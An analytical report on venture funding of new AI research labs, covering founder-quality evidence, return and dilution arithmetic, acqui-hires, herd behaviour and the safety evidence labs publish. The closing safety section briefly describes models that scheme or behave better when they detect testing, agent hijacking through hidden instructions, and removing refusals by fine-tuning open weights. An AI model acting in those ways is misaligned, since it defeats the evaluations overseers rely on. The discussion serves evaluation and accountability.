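Good founders tend to have good ideas, so without randomisation nobody could tell which of the two had attracted an investor. Recipients who opened an email clicked through to the startup's profile 16.5% of the time. Including the team's background raised that rate by 2.2 percentage points. Including traction raised it by 1.6 points and including existing investors raised it by 1.0, but neither effect was statistically significant. Experienced investors responded only to information about the team, while people who had never invested before responded to all three kinds of information.

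The experiment gives stronger evidence that pedigree alone gets investors' attention. AngelList showed a team's background if, for example, the founders had attended Stanford or MIT, or had worked at Google or PayPal. The typical neolab founder's record is much closer to this than to an earlier company that went public. The evidence is weaker for the common summary that investors care about the team and not about traction, because the effects of 2.2 and 1.6 points are close together, and one being significant and the other not doesn't establish that they differ.

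Bernstein and his colleagues also tested whether investors cared about the team only as a sign that the idea was good. If so, investors who specialise in a startup's field should have cared less about the team, because they can judge the idea themselves. They responded just as strongly, which suggests that investors also value a team's ability to carry out the plan. This result is not conclusive, because even a specialist can judge only so much from a paragraph in an email. In the 2017 version of their paper, Bernstein and his colleagues concluded that investing on the basis of team information is a rational strategy. However, a click shows that an investor wanted to know more, and the researchers did not follow the startups long enough to learn which records predicted success.

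### Whether strong teams do better in the long run

Jang and Kaplan (2025), in *Venture Capital Start-up Selection*, studied more than 8,000 deals that one early-stage American venture firm considered between 2015 and 2021. The firm scored startups on their team, market, product and prospects for an eventual sale or listing, and the researchers compared those scores with what happened later. The team score was the best predictor of whether a startup raised at least $1 million. The market and product scores were better predictors of rounds above $10 million and long-term success.

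This pattern would be expected if investors give founders too much weight. Raising a first $1 million depends on persuading investors, who look at the team, so a high team score partly predicts what other investors will like. Later success depends more on customers. Jang and Kaplan interpret their results this way. In February 2025 they wrote that the team score did not explain larger financings or success, but in August they softened the claim, writing only that market and product explained these outcomes better than the team score did.

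But the firm may have turned away most weak teams before scoring the rest. The remaining teams would then have been fairly similar, and differences between them would predict little even if team quality mattered a lot. Height predicts scoring poorly among basketball players for the same reason. The data also come from a single firm, whose partners may have been better at judging markets than people. Still, this is the most direct evidence available, and it counts against treating a strong team as a sufficient reason to invest.

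*Startup Success Prediction and VC Portfolio Simulation Using Crunchbase Data* (Potanin, Chertok and colleagues, 2023) summarises a study in which startups with more favourable Twitter sentiment and startups with patents both had higher valuations, but only patents were also associated with long-term investment success. Spence's theory would predict this difference, because favourable tweets are easy to obtain, while a patent requires an invention that an examiner accepts. Public excitement about a neolab resembles the tweets more than the patents.

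Matthew Higgins, Paula Stephan and Jerry Thursby examined whether star scientists signaled quality when biotech companies first sold shares to the public. The money raised in a share offering measures what investors believed about a company on that day. If a Nobel laureate's name brings in more money, investors trusted the name, but finding out whether they were right would require following the company's drugs through trials.

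Another way to compare people with ideas is to see which of them successful companies keep. In *Should Investors Bet on the Jockey or the Horse?*, Kaplan, Sensoy and Strömberg (2009) followed 50 venture-backed companies from an early business plan to a stock market listing and, where possible, to about three years after it. The jockey is the management and the horse is the business. Only one company changed its core business, but 72% of the chief executives from the business plan were still in charge at the listing and 44% about three years later. Kaplan and his colleagues concluded that investors should, at the margin, put more weight on the business, because a company can replace a poor manager more easily than a poor idea.

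All 50 companies went public, which limits the argument. If failed companies also kept their original business but nearly all of them lost their managers, good early management might have separated the successes from the failures. Kaplan and his co-authors acknowledged this possibility but thought it unlikely. They found similar results for all the non-financial startups that went public in 2004, of which 7.5% had changed their line of business, but that sample also left out companies that failed before going public.

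The companies were also further along than a new lab. At the time of the business plan, the median company was almost two years old and had 22 employees, and many already had patents or products that would remain if a founder left. In Chicago Booth's *Bet on the Horse*, Kaplan says that venture capitalists should bet on the business "except—perhaps—for raw start-ups", which would include a neolab with no published method.

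### Researchers who become founders

Most neolab founders have a different record from the people in these studies. Jeff Dean and Mira Murati, for example, had been senior employees, not founders. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, is closer to the repeat founders that Gompers and colleagues followed. The others would count as first-time founders under the study's definitions, so the 30% figure does not apply to them.

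Two older studies compared founders by their previous jobs and reached different results. Gompers and colleagues cite Aaron Chatterji's work on medical devices, which found that startups founded by former employees of prominent companies had higher valuations, raised their first money sooner and won product approval faster. Valuations and early funding again reflect investors' judgements, but a regulator decides approval, so this is some evidence that experience at a leading company carries over to a startup. But Kaplan and his co-authors cite Christine Beckman and Diane Burton's study of young Silicon Valley companies, in which the founding team's background predicted neither venture funding nor a stock market listing.

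There is a good argument for giving a researcher's record more weight than the general figures imply, because skills should carry over better when the job changes less. A founder who once sold software to banks and now sells it to hospitals faces a largely new task, while a researcher who leaves Google DeepMind to train models at a new lab will do much the same work, often with the same colleagues. The argument is strongest for a lab that plans to scale up a known approach. It is weaker for a lab whose pitch is that the leading labs are wrong, because success with the established method doesn't show that a researcher can find new ones.

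Many of these researchers are also new to running a lab. They have to hire, settle disputes over direction and decide when to abandon a favourite idea, with no larger company to correct them. A record in capability research is evidence of research ability, but there is no obvious reason to treat it as strong evidence about safety.

It is also hard to credit individuals for large models, because big teams build them with enormous computers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project at a rich lab succeeds 60% of the time under an outstanding leader and 40% of the time under an average one, because good colleagues and ample computing help compensate for an average leader. A success then multiplies the odds that the leader is outstanding by only 1.5. If a small project with few resources succeeds 60% of the time under an outstanding leader and 10% under an average one, a success multiplies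 those odds by 6. The more a lab's resources contributed to a famous result, the less the result shows about any one person involved.

Investors can partly address this problem by asking former colleagues who had the key ideas and who made the decisions. Colleagues know things that a CV omits, but they may also be friends, future employees or co-investors. The problem is smaller when a group leaves together, because the investor is backing more of the team that earned the credit. But the group still leaves behind the former employer's computers, data and engineering support.

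Recent research on predicting startup success offers little help. *Deconstructing the Crystal Ball* (Jafari, Mobini Dehkordi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 57 studies that used machine learning to make such predictions. Thirty-four included facts about the founders, but 39 relied on funding history, which a lab raising its first round does not have. The studies also defined success differently. *Beyond Isolated Investor* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2025), for instance, used simulated investors to predict whether a startup would raise more money within a year of its first round. By that measure, Flapping Airplanes, Mirendil and SSI had all succeeded before releasing a product. A model trained on such outcomes could end up predicting that famous founders raise money, which investors already know.

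No public study seems to have followed AI lab founders to an outcome that doesn't depend on investors' opinions, and a convincing one may be a long way off. Suppose that unknown founders succeed 5% of the time and celebrated researchers 8%. By a standard calculation, a study would need about 1,050 labs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The broadest published count has 119 labs. A smaller sample would be enough to detect a much larger effect, but most of these labs are less than three years old, and Gompers and colleagues waited seven years after the last company in their sample was founded before counting successes. Until more outcomes are known, any estimate of how much a famous researcher's name adds to a lab's chances is mostly a guess.

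## Why investors accept thin evidence

A few very large wins pay for a venture fund's many losses, so a 4% chance of such a win can justify the price of a share. But if the price is high enough, even certain success would not return enough money. An investor therefore has to consider the odds, today's valuation, and how much money the lab has yet to raise.

### Returns and dilution

Leonis compares two labs that both end up worth $100 billion. The first, a superintelligence lab, is valued at $32 billion today and needs another $15 billion before it can sell anything. The second is valued at $1 billion and needs another $300 million. Leonis calculates that an investor today would make about 2.5 times their money on the first lab and 87 times on the second.

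The money still to come matters because the lab raises it by selling new shares, which leaves existing investors with a smaller part of the company. This is called dilution. If the expensive lab sells $15 billion of shares at today's valuation, it is worth $47 billion afterwards, and an investor who held 10% of it now holds 10% × 32/47, or 6.8%. In general:

return = (final value ÷ today's valuation) × (valuation at the later sale ÷ (valuation at the later sale + new cash))

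If later shares sell at today's price, the expensive lab returns 2.1 times an investor's money and the cheap one 77 times. Both figures are lower than Leonis's, which fit later shares selling at twice today's valuation. The same assumption explains its estimate that the expensive lab would have to reach nearly $400 billion to return ten times an investor's money. Leonis doesn't state this assumption, which is generous because a lab that has to raise money without results may not get a higher price.

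Venture funds often aim to return about three times what they invest, or a little under 12% a year over ten years. If a failed lab returns nothing, an expected threefold return requires a chance of success equal to 3 divided by the multiple a successful lab returns. The last row of the table adds a harder case, in which a cheap lab turns out to need $30 billion and sells its new shares at ten times today's valuation.

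| Lab | Price of later shares | Return at $100 billion | Chance needed for threefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32 billion, needs $15 billion | today's | 2.1 times | 141%, impossible |
| $32 billion, needs $15 billion | twice today's | 2.5 times | 119%, impossible |
| $1 billion, needs $0.3 billion | today's | 77 times | 3.9% |
| $1 billion, needs $0.3 billion | twice today's | 87 times | 3.5% |
| $1 billion, needs $30 billion | ten times today's | 25 times | 12% |

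Even if the expensive lab were certain to reach a $100 billion valuation, it could not return three times an investor's money, so anyone who invests at a valuation of $32 billion must have a bigger outcome in mind. If the lab has a 20% chance of success and sells later shares at today's price, it would have to end up worth about $705 billion to meet that target. Outcomes on that scale are possible, since OpenAI and Anthropic have valuations in the hundreds of billions, but the investor needs this lab to get there too.

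The cheap lab looks much better, mostly because it needs little additional money. A lab that wants to compete with OpenAI probably can't stay that cheap. According to Radical Ventures, a lab on the route to the frontier raises tens of billions of dollars, which is closer to the last row.

Even a fund that gets the odds right can do badly. If it puts equal sums into 20 cheap labs, each with a 3.9% chance of success, it will triple its money on average. But if the labs' outcomes are independent, there is a 45% chance that they all fail and the fund loses everything.

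Evidence is more valuable when a large win is possible, because it helps investors find the labs that are better bets. Suppose an investor could run a small experiment that 90% of working methods pass, along with 30% of the rest. For a cheap lab with a 3.9% chance of having a working method, a pass raises that chance to about 11% and the expected return from 3 times the money to more than 8 times. A failure lowers the chance to about 0.6%, and the investor should then expect to lose more than half the money.

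Leonis sorted its labs by how much it costs to test their research and how quickly a working result could earn money. About 90% of the capital had gone to labs whose research is expensive to test. Only 8% had gone to labs whose research is cheap to test and quick to sell, the kind that suits an ordinary venture fund. Investors in the expensive labs must be counting on enormous wins, or on something besides the value of the shares.

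### The acqui-hire as a floor under losses

In an acqui-hire, a larger company hires a startup's staff, and often licenses its technology, instead of buying a working business. Leonis argues that these deals limit what investors can lose, because a good team is worth something even if its company fails. It estimates that perhaps a few thousand people in the world could credibly lead a training run near the frontier, and that a new lab hiring senior researchers has to compete with retention offers of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

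Leonis gives Inflection, Adept and Character.AI as examples. All three developed AI models under well-known researchers and lost their founders to larger companies in 2024. The companies did not publish the full terms of the deals, so the figures below come mostly from press reports, chiefly in The Information, Semafor and the Wall Street Journal.

| Lab and new employer | Money raised | Last valuation | Reported payment | Reported result for investors |
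|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, Microsoft | about $1.5 billion | $4 billion | about $650 million | 1.1 to 1.5 times their money |
| Adept, Amazon | $414 million | about $1 billion | about $330 million | roughly their money back |
| Character.AI, Google | about $193 million | $1 billion | about $2.7 billion | about 2.5 times for the latest investors |

Inflection's $650 million could not have returned 1.1 times $1.5 billion, so investors may not have paid in the full $1.5 billion, or some of it may have been computing credit. Still, investors in all three labs seem to have recovered about what they put in or more, which is a good result for companies that could not keep their founders.

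The founders often did better than investors. Noam Shazeer, who started Character.AI after leaving Google, reportedly made hundreds of millions of dollars from his shares when he went back. The new employer also pays the staff it hires directly, not through the startup. Investors normally have a contractual right to get their money back before founders receive anything from a sale, but a licence combined with job offers is not clearly a sale. Radical Ventures warns that some of these deals give investors a limited payout or none, and that the pool of likely buyers is small and shrinking.

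Another company can also hire a lab's staff one at a time without owing the lab's investors anything. Half of Thinking Machines' co-founders left without a deal to compensate its investors.

The prospect of an acqui-hire also protects investors less as rounds get larger. Google's $2.7 billion was about 14 times what Character.AI had raised. The same payment would cover less than a fifth of the $15 billion that Leonis's expensive lab still needs, before counting what earlier investors had paid. Even if investors in the cheap lab were guaranteed a refund on failure, the chance of success needed for a threefold return would fall only from 3.9% to 2.6%. A possible acqui-hire can therefore reasonably reassure someone who puts $100 million into a small team, but it does little to support a $32 billion valuation.

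Buyers were still paying for AI labs in 2026. The CODEW's *Startup Funding Watch* (2026) describes a $6 billion deal in August between Nvidia and Poolside, a developer of coding models, as a combination of licence, hiring and investment, and as Nvidia's third such deal. Radical Ventures had named Poolside as a lab that the leading companies had overtaken, so Nvidia may have paid a high price for a lab that was falling behind. Earlier investors' returns depend on how the $6 billion was divided, since a licence fee can reach them while new investment normally stays in the company. In May, the software company SAP bought Prior Labs, which makes models for data in tables. Joshi and colleagues put SAP's commitment at more than €1 billion, though that could include future spending on the lab as well as payments to its shareholders.

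### Investors with something to sell

Nvidia held shares in 34 of the labs that Leonis studied, more than any venture firm. *Sierra Hits a $30B Valuation, Nvidia Backs 48 AI Neolabs* (Dominguez, 2026) gives a higher number, 48, in late November, but the two counts may use different definitions of a neolab. Nvidia is a very active investor in general, and it or its venture arm took part in 79 of 903 venture rounds of $100 million or more in the year to September 2026, according to Datahyena's *A chipmaker was in one of every eleven $100M rounds*. That is about 9% of those rounds, whereas Nvidia held shares in 29% of Leonis's labs. *Nvidia equity investments hit $99bn in two years* (Dina, 2026) reports that its shareholdings were worth $99 billion by September, about half of that in private companies, and that many of the companies bought its chips.

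A chip supplier can profit from investing in a lab even if the lab fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Nvidia supplies $1 billion of a $2 billion round, that the lab spends 60% of the round on Nvidia's chips, and that Nvidia keeps 70 cents of each dollar of sales after the cost of making the chips. The lab buys $1.2 billion of chips, which earns Nvidia $840 million. Nvidia then breaks even if its shares are worth 16% of what it paid, while the other investors need theirs to be worth 100%. Nvidia's proposed investment in Thinking Machines, which would make up half of a round, would have roughly this structure.

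The calculation works only if the lab would not have bought the chips without Nvidia's money and Nvidia could not have sold them to someone else. When chips are scarce, another customer would probably have bought them, in which case the investment adds little to sales. Nvidia may have longer-term reasons to invest, such as keeping promising labs on its hardware and preventing a few large customers from dominating demand.

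Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced in March that Nvidia had made a "significant investment" in it and that it would deploy at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, starting in early 2027. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $50 billion or more, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. A $5 billion round could not cover that, so Thinking Machines will presumably rent much of the capacity or build it up as revenue grows. But sales of that size could easily matter more to Nvidia than the value of its shares in the lab.

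Some investors have reasons to invest besides a return on their stake, so they can sensibly accept thinner evidence than a pension fund's money manager should. Cloud companies want customers for their data centres. Governments and state-backed funds may want a domestic AI industry or a military capability. Leonis compares the most expensive labs to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which the US government funded without expecting a profit.

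### Fear of missing the winner

An investor who backs a failed lab loses only the stake, while one who turns down Leonis's cheap lab misses a gain of 76 times the stake if the lab succeeds. This difference is a good reason to tolerate many bad investments, and venture capitalists often cite it to explain why they moved quickly.

The case for investing quickly on thin evidence depends on a low entry price. For a lab valued at $32 billion, success brings a gain of only about 1.1 times the stake, so missing a winner costs about as much as backing a loser. An investor who learned to move fast on cheap startups could easily do the same with such a lab, where there is much less reason to hurry.

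The size of venture funds adds to the pressure to accept thin evidence. Three firms took 48.1% of the money US venture firms raised in the first half of 2026, according to an analysis that Dominguez summarises. A firm with many billions of dollars cannot invest it all in $5 million deals, because its partners don't have time for thousands of companies. A lab that wants $1 billion at once solves that problem. Managers also usually collect an annual fee based on the size of the fund, whether or not its investments succeed.

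Competition between investors also tends to select the most optimistic one. Suppose five investors put a lab's chance of success at 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% and 8%. The investor who estimates 8% will offer the highest price, although the average estimate is 4.4% and nobody has better information. Economists call this tendency for the winning bidder to overpay the winner's curse. It gets worse as evidence gets thinner, because estimates then vary more. A careful bidder would lower its offer to allow for this, but it would then lose most of the popular deals.

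### Following other investors

An investor may also join a round because others have. Those others may know something the investor doesn't. Copying them can also protect a manager's reputation, as David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein described in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990).

"Herd Behavior and Investment" (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) quotes Keynes's remark that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally" and offers a model of why. Two managers decide one after the other whether to invest, and neither they nor their employers know which managers are able. Able managers receive useful information about the same facts, which tends to lead them to the same choice, while the others receive noise. An employer who sees two managers make the same choice therefore thinks better of both, even if the investment fails, since bad luck can mislead two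 able people at once. This gives the second manager a reason to copy the first, even when their own information favors the opposite choice.

The argument holds only if able managers make the same mistakes. If their mistakes were unrelated, managers would earn no extra credit for agreeing with a colleague and would lose this reason to copy. Neolab investors probably meet the condition fairly well, since they hear the same pitches and consult many of the same researchers. They also wait years to learn whether they were right, and until then their backers can judge them only by their co-investors and the valuations of later rounds.

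An investor who copies an earlier one also misleads later investors. Suppose a method has a 20% chance of working, and each firm's reviewers approve 70% of methods that work and 30% of those that don't. Firm A's reviewers approve the method, which raises the chance to 37%. Firm B's reviewers reject it, which brings the chance back to 20%, but Firm B invests anyway because Firm A did. Only Firm B knows about the rejection, and it has no reason to mention it, so Firm C assumes that both reviews were favourable and puts the chance at 58% instead of 20%.

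There is no direct evidence that this has happened in a neolab round. Oversubscribed rounds and rapidly rising valuations fit the theory, but they would look the same if every investor had seen strong results in private.

Investors in FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, did admit to relying on each other. FTX raised about $1.8 billion from investors and was valued at $32 billion in January 2022. It went bankrupt that November, after its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, secretly moved customers' deposits to his own trading firm. Kevin O'Leary, a television investor who held shares in FTX and was also its paid spokesman, told CNBC afterwards, "We relied on each other's due diligence." He had an interest in spreading the blame, but the admission was also embarrassing.

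Bankman-Fried's personal appeal also played a part. Sequoia, one of the best-known venture firms, put more than $200 million into FTX and its American affiliate. In a profile that Sequoia published shortly before the collapse, a partner reacts to his pitch by typing "I LOVE THIS FOUNDER" in the meeting's chat. Matt Huang later testified that he had worried about the lack of a proper board, and that Bankman-Fried did not want investors as directors, but Huang's firm, Paradigm, still invested $278 million.

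Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, said it spent about eight months on due diligence and studied FTX's audited accounts before investing $275 million in the company. It also interviewed employees, people in the industry and other investors. If those investors had relied on Temasek's interest, or on each other's, talking to them added less than it seemed to. John Ray, who took over FTX after it went bankrupt, found that it did not have an accurate list of its bank accounts. An investor could have asked for a list and checked it with the banks, although a founder willing to lie about deposits might have deceived investors anyway.

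At FTX, a long list of respected names gave each new investor confidence, though no one had verified the most important fact about the business. The same applies to neolabs, although a neolab whose method doesn't work is not a fraud, as FTX was. FTX's investors also had more to check than a neolab's do, because FTX had customers and accounts.

### How the labs have fared

By late 2026, few of the labs had shown they could earn money. Rojas cites a count showing that fewer than 35% of neolabs had anything on sale. This does not prove failure, since many were less than two years old and their investors had agreed to wait.

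Thinking Machines had made the most commercial progress of the labs that raised very large seed rounds. It opened Tinker, its tool for customising models, to all customers in December 2025. By early September 2026 its revenue run rate (roughly the latest month's revenue times twelve) was reportedly above $100 million, and another report a few days later put it in the "hundreds of millions". The company has not published a figure. FutureSearch, a forecasting site, estimated $150 million to $250 million in late November. Even the lowest of these figures is unusually high for a product's first nine months.

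Thinking Machines' revenue is still so small that, at the proposed valuation of $40 billion, investors would be paying 160 to 400 times annual revenue. Joshi and colleagues report that the most highly valued software companies trade at 15 to 18 times the next year's revenue. At 18 times, a $40 billion company needs $2.2 billion in annual revenue. FutureSearch gives Thinking Machines a 10% chance of a run rate above $1.4 billion by the end of 2027. It also notes that customers can take the open models they have customised and run them elsewhere, which would limit what the company earns from each customer.

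The seed investors have a large paper gain at that price, but nobody had paid that price by early November, so the gain is weak evidence that their decision to invest was sound. Neither SSI nor Flapping Airplanes, which had a combined valuation of $38 billion, had a product on sale.

### OpenAI and Anthropic as precedents

Optimists reply that an investor who had insisted on revenue would have missed OpenAI and Anthropic, which also began as research bets. Leonis adds that AI research can now pay off unusually fast, and Tinker's growth supports this. A lab with a better model can have paying customers within months, while a drug company may wait a decade between a discovery and its first sale.

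In 2022, FTX invested about $500 million in Anthropic, which had no product at the time. FTX's bankruptcy administrators sold the shares for about $1.3 billion in 2024, and would have made far more by waiting. FTX was very badly run, so its profit on Anthropic shows that a single success is weak evidence of an investor's judgment.

The precedents are also less similar to today's neolabs than they seem, because OpenAI and Anthropic raised very large sums after they had produced technical results. OpenAI started as a non-profit supported by donations. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, OpenAI had already published GPT-2, a language model that outsiders could read about and partly test. Anthropic's first round, in 2021, was $124 million. By the time it raised $580 million a year later, its researchers had published papers on how language models work and how to train them as assistants.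 Thinking Machines and AMI Labs each raised more in their seed rounds than Anthropic did in its first two rounds combined.

Research near the frontier costs more than it did in 2021, and optimists can fairly cite this to explain why a lab eventually needs a large budget. It doesn't explain why the lab needs all the money before its first experiment. Mirendil, for example, trained a model from scratch with less than $10 million of computing.

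Two famous successes are also weak evidence of the odds without a count of the failures. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, co-founded the Canadian company Element AI in 2016. It raised about $257 million and reportedly sold for about $230 million in 2020. The count should also include Inflection, Adept and Character.AI, none of which matched OpenAI's success.

Even if the optimists are right about the technology, investors may not profit from it. Leonis points to the railways, which transformed the economy but repeatedly ruined their investors, and to the telecoms companies that built the internet's infrastructure and then went bankrupt. A neolab could make an important discovery and still disappoint its shareholders if competitors copy it within months or the lab has to sell most of its equity to pay for computers.

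## What these labs say about safety and what they publish

A neolab that succeeds may run very capable AI, and several of these labs promise that theirs will be safe. They differ widely in what they publish to support that promise. Thinking Machines has released models and described how it and four outside organisations tested them, while SSI has published little more than a statement of its goal.

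The table covers seven labs, including two not mentioned earlier: Reflection AI, which builds models that anyone can download, and Humans&, another neolab. A lab marked "Not examined" may or may not have made a claim or published evidence.

| Lab | Safety claim | What an outsider can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| SSI | "our safety always remains ahead" | A mission statement |
| Thinking Machines | "maintaining a high safety bar" | Downloadable models, a summary of internal and outside tests, an outline of a release policy |
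| Reflection AI | None on its research page, which favours technology "open to interrogation" | A downloadable model and tools for testing customised versions |
| AMI Labs | "controllable and safe" | A description of the planned design |
| Discovery Loop | None in its stated mission | Its legal form, a public benefit corporation |
| Mirendil | Not examined | A training result, which is capability evidence |
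| Humans& | Not examined | Not examined |

### What SSI's promises would have to mean

Safe Superintelligence Inc. promises on its website to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. In August 2025, the site listed no safety framework, tests, research papers or staff responsible for safety.

SSI's promise to keep safety ahead of capability isn't testable. The two have no common unit, so nobody can say beforehand what observation would show that safety had fallen behind. SSI could fix this by listing the dangerous abilities it expects its models to gain and the safeguard each one requires. Safety would then be ahead if every safeguard had passed its test before a model gained the matching ability.

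Suppose, with made-up figures, that a model succeeds in 10% of attempts to break into a well-defended computer network, and SSI decides that a model with a 50% success rate would need a safeguard that reliably stops it from attacking anyone. If the rate rises by 15 percentage points with each doubling of computing power, the tenfold increase that SSI expects from its deal with Nvidia would take it to about 60%. Testing only before and after the increase would reveal the problem too late, and testing at every doubling would too, because the results would be 25%, 40% and then 55%. SSI would therefore also need a safety margin. If it required a working safeguard at 35%, it would have to stop after the second doubling, at 40%, and wait until the safeguard passed. Anyone with the test records could then check whether SSI had kept its promise.

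The *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template on the website of METR, which evaluates AI models, has most of these parts. It includes fixed points for testing during development, risk tiers, estimates of when the lab may reach the next tier, and safety margins. SSI could fill in such a template without revealing its research. A framework can't show that the thresholds are sensible or that the lab will follow them, and the lab can rewrite it. But if the lab also publishes its test results, outsiders can see when it breaks its own rules.

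In the July 2026 announcement of its investment, Nvidia wrote that SSI had been pursuing research to unlock a "powerful and robustly aligned" AI. Neither company claimed that SSI had achieved this aim. An *aligned* AI is roughly one that tries to do what its developers intend, so testing for alignment requires a written account of the intended behaviour. To make "robustly" testable, SSI would also have to name the conditions under which that behaviour should hold. These might include unfamiliar tasks, users who try to trick the model, further training by someone else, and situations in which the model believes nobody is watching.

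SSI would also need to say how often the AI may fail. If testers run 3,000 independent trials and see no failure, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate in such trials is below about 0.1%. At that rate, an AI that takes a million actions could still fail a thousand times. That bound also does not apply to situations unlike the trials, and a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. Testing can therefore refute a claim of robust alignment much more easily than confirm it, especially for a superintelligence that does not yet exist. SSI could at least show that models trained with its method fail less often than models trained with a standard one, and that the advantage grows with model size.

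The announcement lists Sutskever's contributions to AlexNet, AlphaGo, the GPT models and OpenAI's o1, all of them capability achievements. It leaves out his more relevant work in 2023 and 2024, when he co-led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which studied how people could control AI more capable than themselves. That work is a good reason to believe he takes the problem seriously, but it doesn't show whether SSI has solved it.

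SSI also says that its business model insulates safety from "short-term commercial pressures". Outsiders cannot easily judge this claim because SSI's agreements with investors, which would show who can replace the management or demand a product, are private. Globes reported that investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress, which suggests that the pressure exists, though he may be able to ignore it.

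SSI has a reasonable case for some secrecy. A paper on a new alignment method might reveal how to build a more capable model, and a lab that has released nothing exposes no customers to harm. However, an unreleased model can still be stolen or misbehave inside the lab. Nvidia's private look at the research led to no published finding on safety, so outsiders still have only SSI's own statements to rely on.

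### Models that anyone can download

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who downloads them can run the model, study it or train it further, and the developer cannot take them back. Thinking Machines and Reflection AI both released weights in 2026, so they had to decide on safety before releasing them.

Thinking Machines Lab says on its website that it will prevent misuse of its models, share recipes for building safe systems, and help outside alignment research by sharing code, datasets and model specifications. After releasing Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small, it described its testing in Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. Staff ran three sets of tests themselves, covering:

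- knowledge and practical skill in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and in cyberattacks;
- harmful requests, including ones made to a model that can use software tools;
- harmful prompts paired with harmless lookalikes, across 17 languages and in text, images and audio.

The company also let four outside organisations test the model before its release, which a bad result could still have stopped. Scale AI looked for violations of the model's written behaviour rules, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, such as those about suicide. FAR.AI tested for weapons and cyberattack abilities. Apollo Research looked for sabotage, for scheming (pursuing hidden aims while appearing cooperative) and for signs that the model detected it was being evaluated.

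Finally, Thinking Machines trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the weapons and cyber tests. This is the most useful of the tests for a downloadable model, because anyone can train away its refusals. The compliant versions gave no help with these tasks beyond what existing open models already provide. This kind of test can miss abilities that a more skilled attacker would bring out, but it is much better evidence than how often the original model refused.

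The post gives conclusions but no scores, so readers can't tell how close the results were. Thinking Machines also judged Inkling by whether it was likely to add material risk beyond existing open models. That test makes sense for a single release, since withholding a model does little good if people can download an equally dangerous one, but it works less well as a permanent rule. If each new model were 10% more dangerous than the last, and every developer considered that increase immaterial, ten releases would make the most dangerous open model about 2.6 times as dangerous. Thinking Machines acknowledges that its approach will have to change as its models approach the frontier.

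Thinking Machines Lab plans to widen access in stages, from a monitored service, to customisation on the company's own computers, to open weights. At the earlier stages it can still cut off a user or withdraw the model. The post does not specify what evidence would justify moving to the next stage or what would pause a release. The company says it will publish a fuller framework with "stop conditions", which outsiders would need to tell whether it had broken its own policy. Its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* provides a separate contact for anyone reporting a safety problem with a model.

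Reflection AI released the weights of Beam, its first large language model, on October 16, 2026. *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the release included code for customising the model and tools for measuring how customisation changes its abilities and safety guardrails. The tools help a careful business notice that it has accidentally weakened a guardrail, but they don't make it harder to remove one deliberately.

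In June 2026 Reflection AI's research page contained no safety claims, and the research it pointed to was work its staff had done before joining. In a job advert, *Member of Technical Staff Safety Lead*, the company sought someone to check that every release meets "the lab's risk thresholds" and to act as a "critical gatekeeper". This is a commitment of sorts, and outsiders could hold a named person in that role responsible. To judge the Beam release, they would also need to know the thresholds, whether anyone held the job at the time, and whether that person could overrule the chief executive.

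Open weights allow outsiders to test what the developer has not reported. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The developer had reported no results for agent security. CAISI found that publicly available attacks never succeeded, and that the model was probably more resistant than other open models but less resistant than the closed American models it was compared with. CAISI could test Beam in the same way, but if it found a weakness after release, people would already have copies of the model.

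### Safety by design and safety by charter

AMI Labs makes a more specific claim than SSI does. It is developing world models, which learn to predict what will happen in the physical world. An AI agent would use one to predict the results of possible actions, then choose a sequence that completes its task "subject to safety guardrails". LeCun (2024) set out the idea in slides for a talk at Harvard, more than a year and a half before he founded the company. He called for AI that is controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Fine-tuning is further training that makes an existing model more likely to behave acceptably. In LeCun's design, the agent would reject any plan that it predicts will break a rule.

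This could be an advantage, because engineers could read the rule and change it. But the rule depends on accurate predictions. A factory robot might reject every plan that it predicts would injure someone and still hit a worker whose movement it failed to predict. AMI says its models ignore unpredictable details, and some of those details could matter for safety. A good test would measure how often the system breaks a rule in situations that its world model predicts badly, and compare that rate with a fine-tuned system's on the same job.

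AMI promises open publications. Other researchers could check and repeat a published experiment. Its results would support the method only under the conditions tested, so a hospital or factory would still need to test the finished product. AMI's website names seven people but doesn't identify any of them as responsible for safety. According to Wikiwand's *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs*, the company is a SASU, an ordinary French company form.

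Discovery Loop is a Delaware public benefit corporation, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), the law firm that advised on its launch. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. Discovery Loop's directors would therefore have a legal basis for delaying a dangerous release at shareholders' expense.

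The directors would seldom have to fear a lawsuit if they went ahead, however. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and in a private company they must together hold at least 2% of the shares. The company must report to shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but Delaware law doesn't require it to publish the report. The charter creates a duty for directors but provides no information about how a model behaves. Anthropic and OpenAI's main business are also public benefit corporations, and both publish long safety reports, so the legal form doesn't explain why a lab publishes little.

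In *Jeff Dean on Launching Discovery Loop*, Jacobs reports that Dean describes Discovery Loop's mission as automating machine learning, science and engineering to speed up discoveries. A company could pursue that mission vigorously and pay little attention to safety.

Safety evidence from Discovery Loop would be especially useful because its agents run experiments and apply what they learn to the company's own models and infrastructure (EconoTimes, *AI Startup Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round*, 2026). The company had run 5,000 loops by early December, about one per person per day for its founding team of 43. Staff could plausibly have reviewed every change at that rate, but not if the agents ran a hundred times as many loops per day. Discovery Loop could publish which changes its agents may make without approval, what share of changes people reviewed, and how often they rejected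 one.

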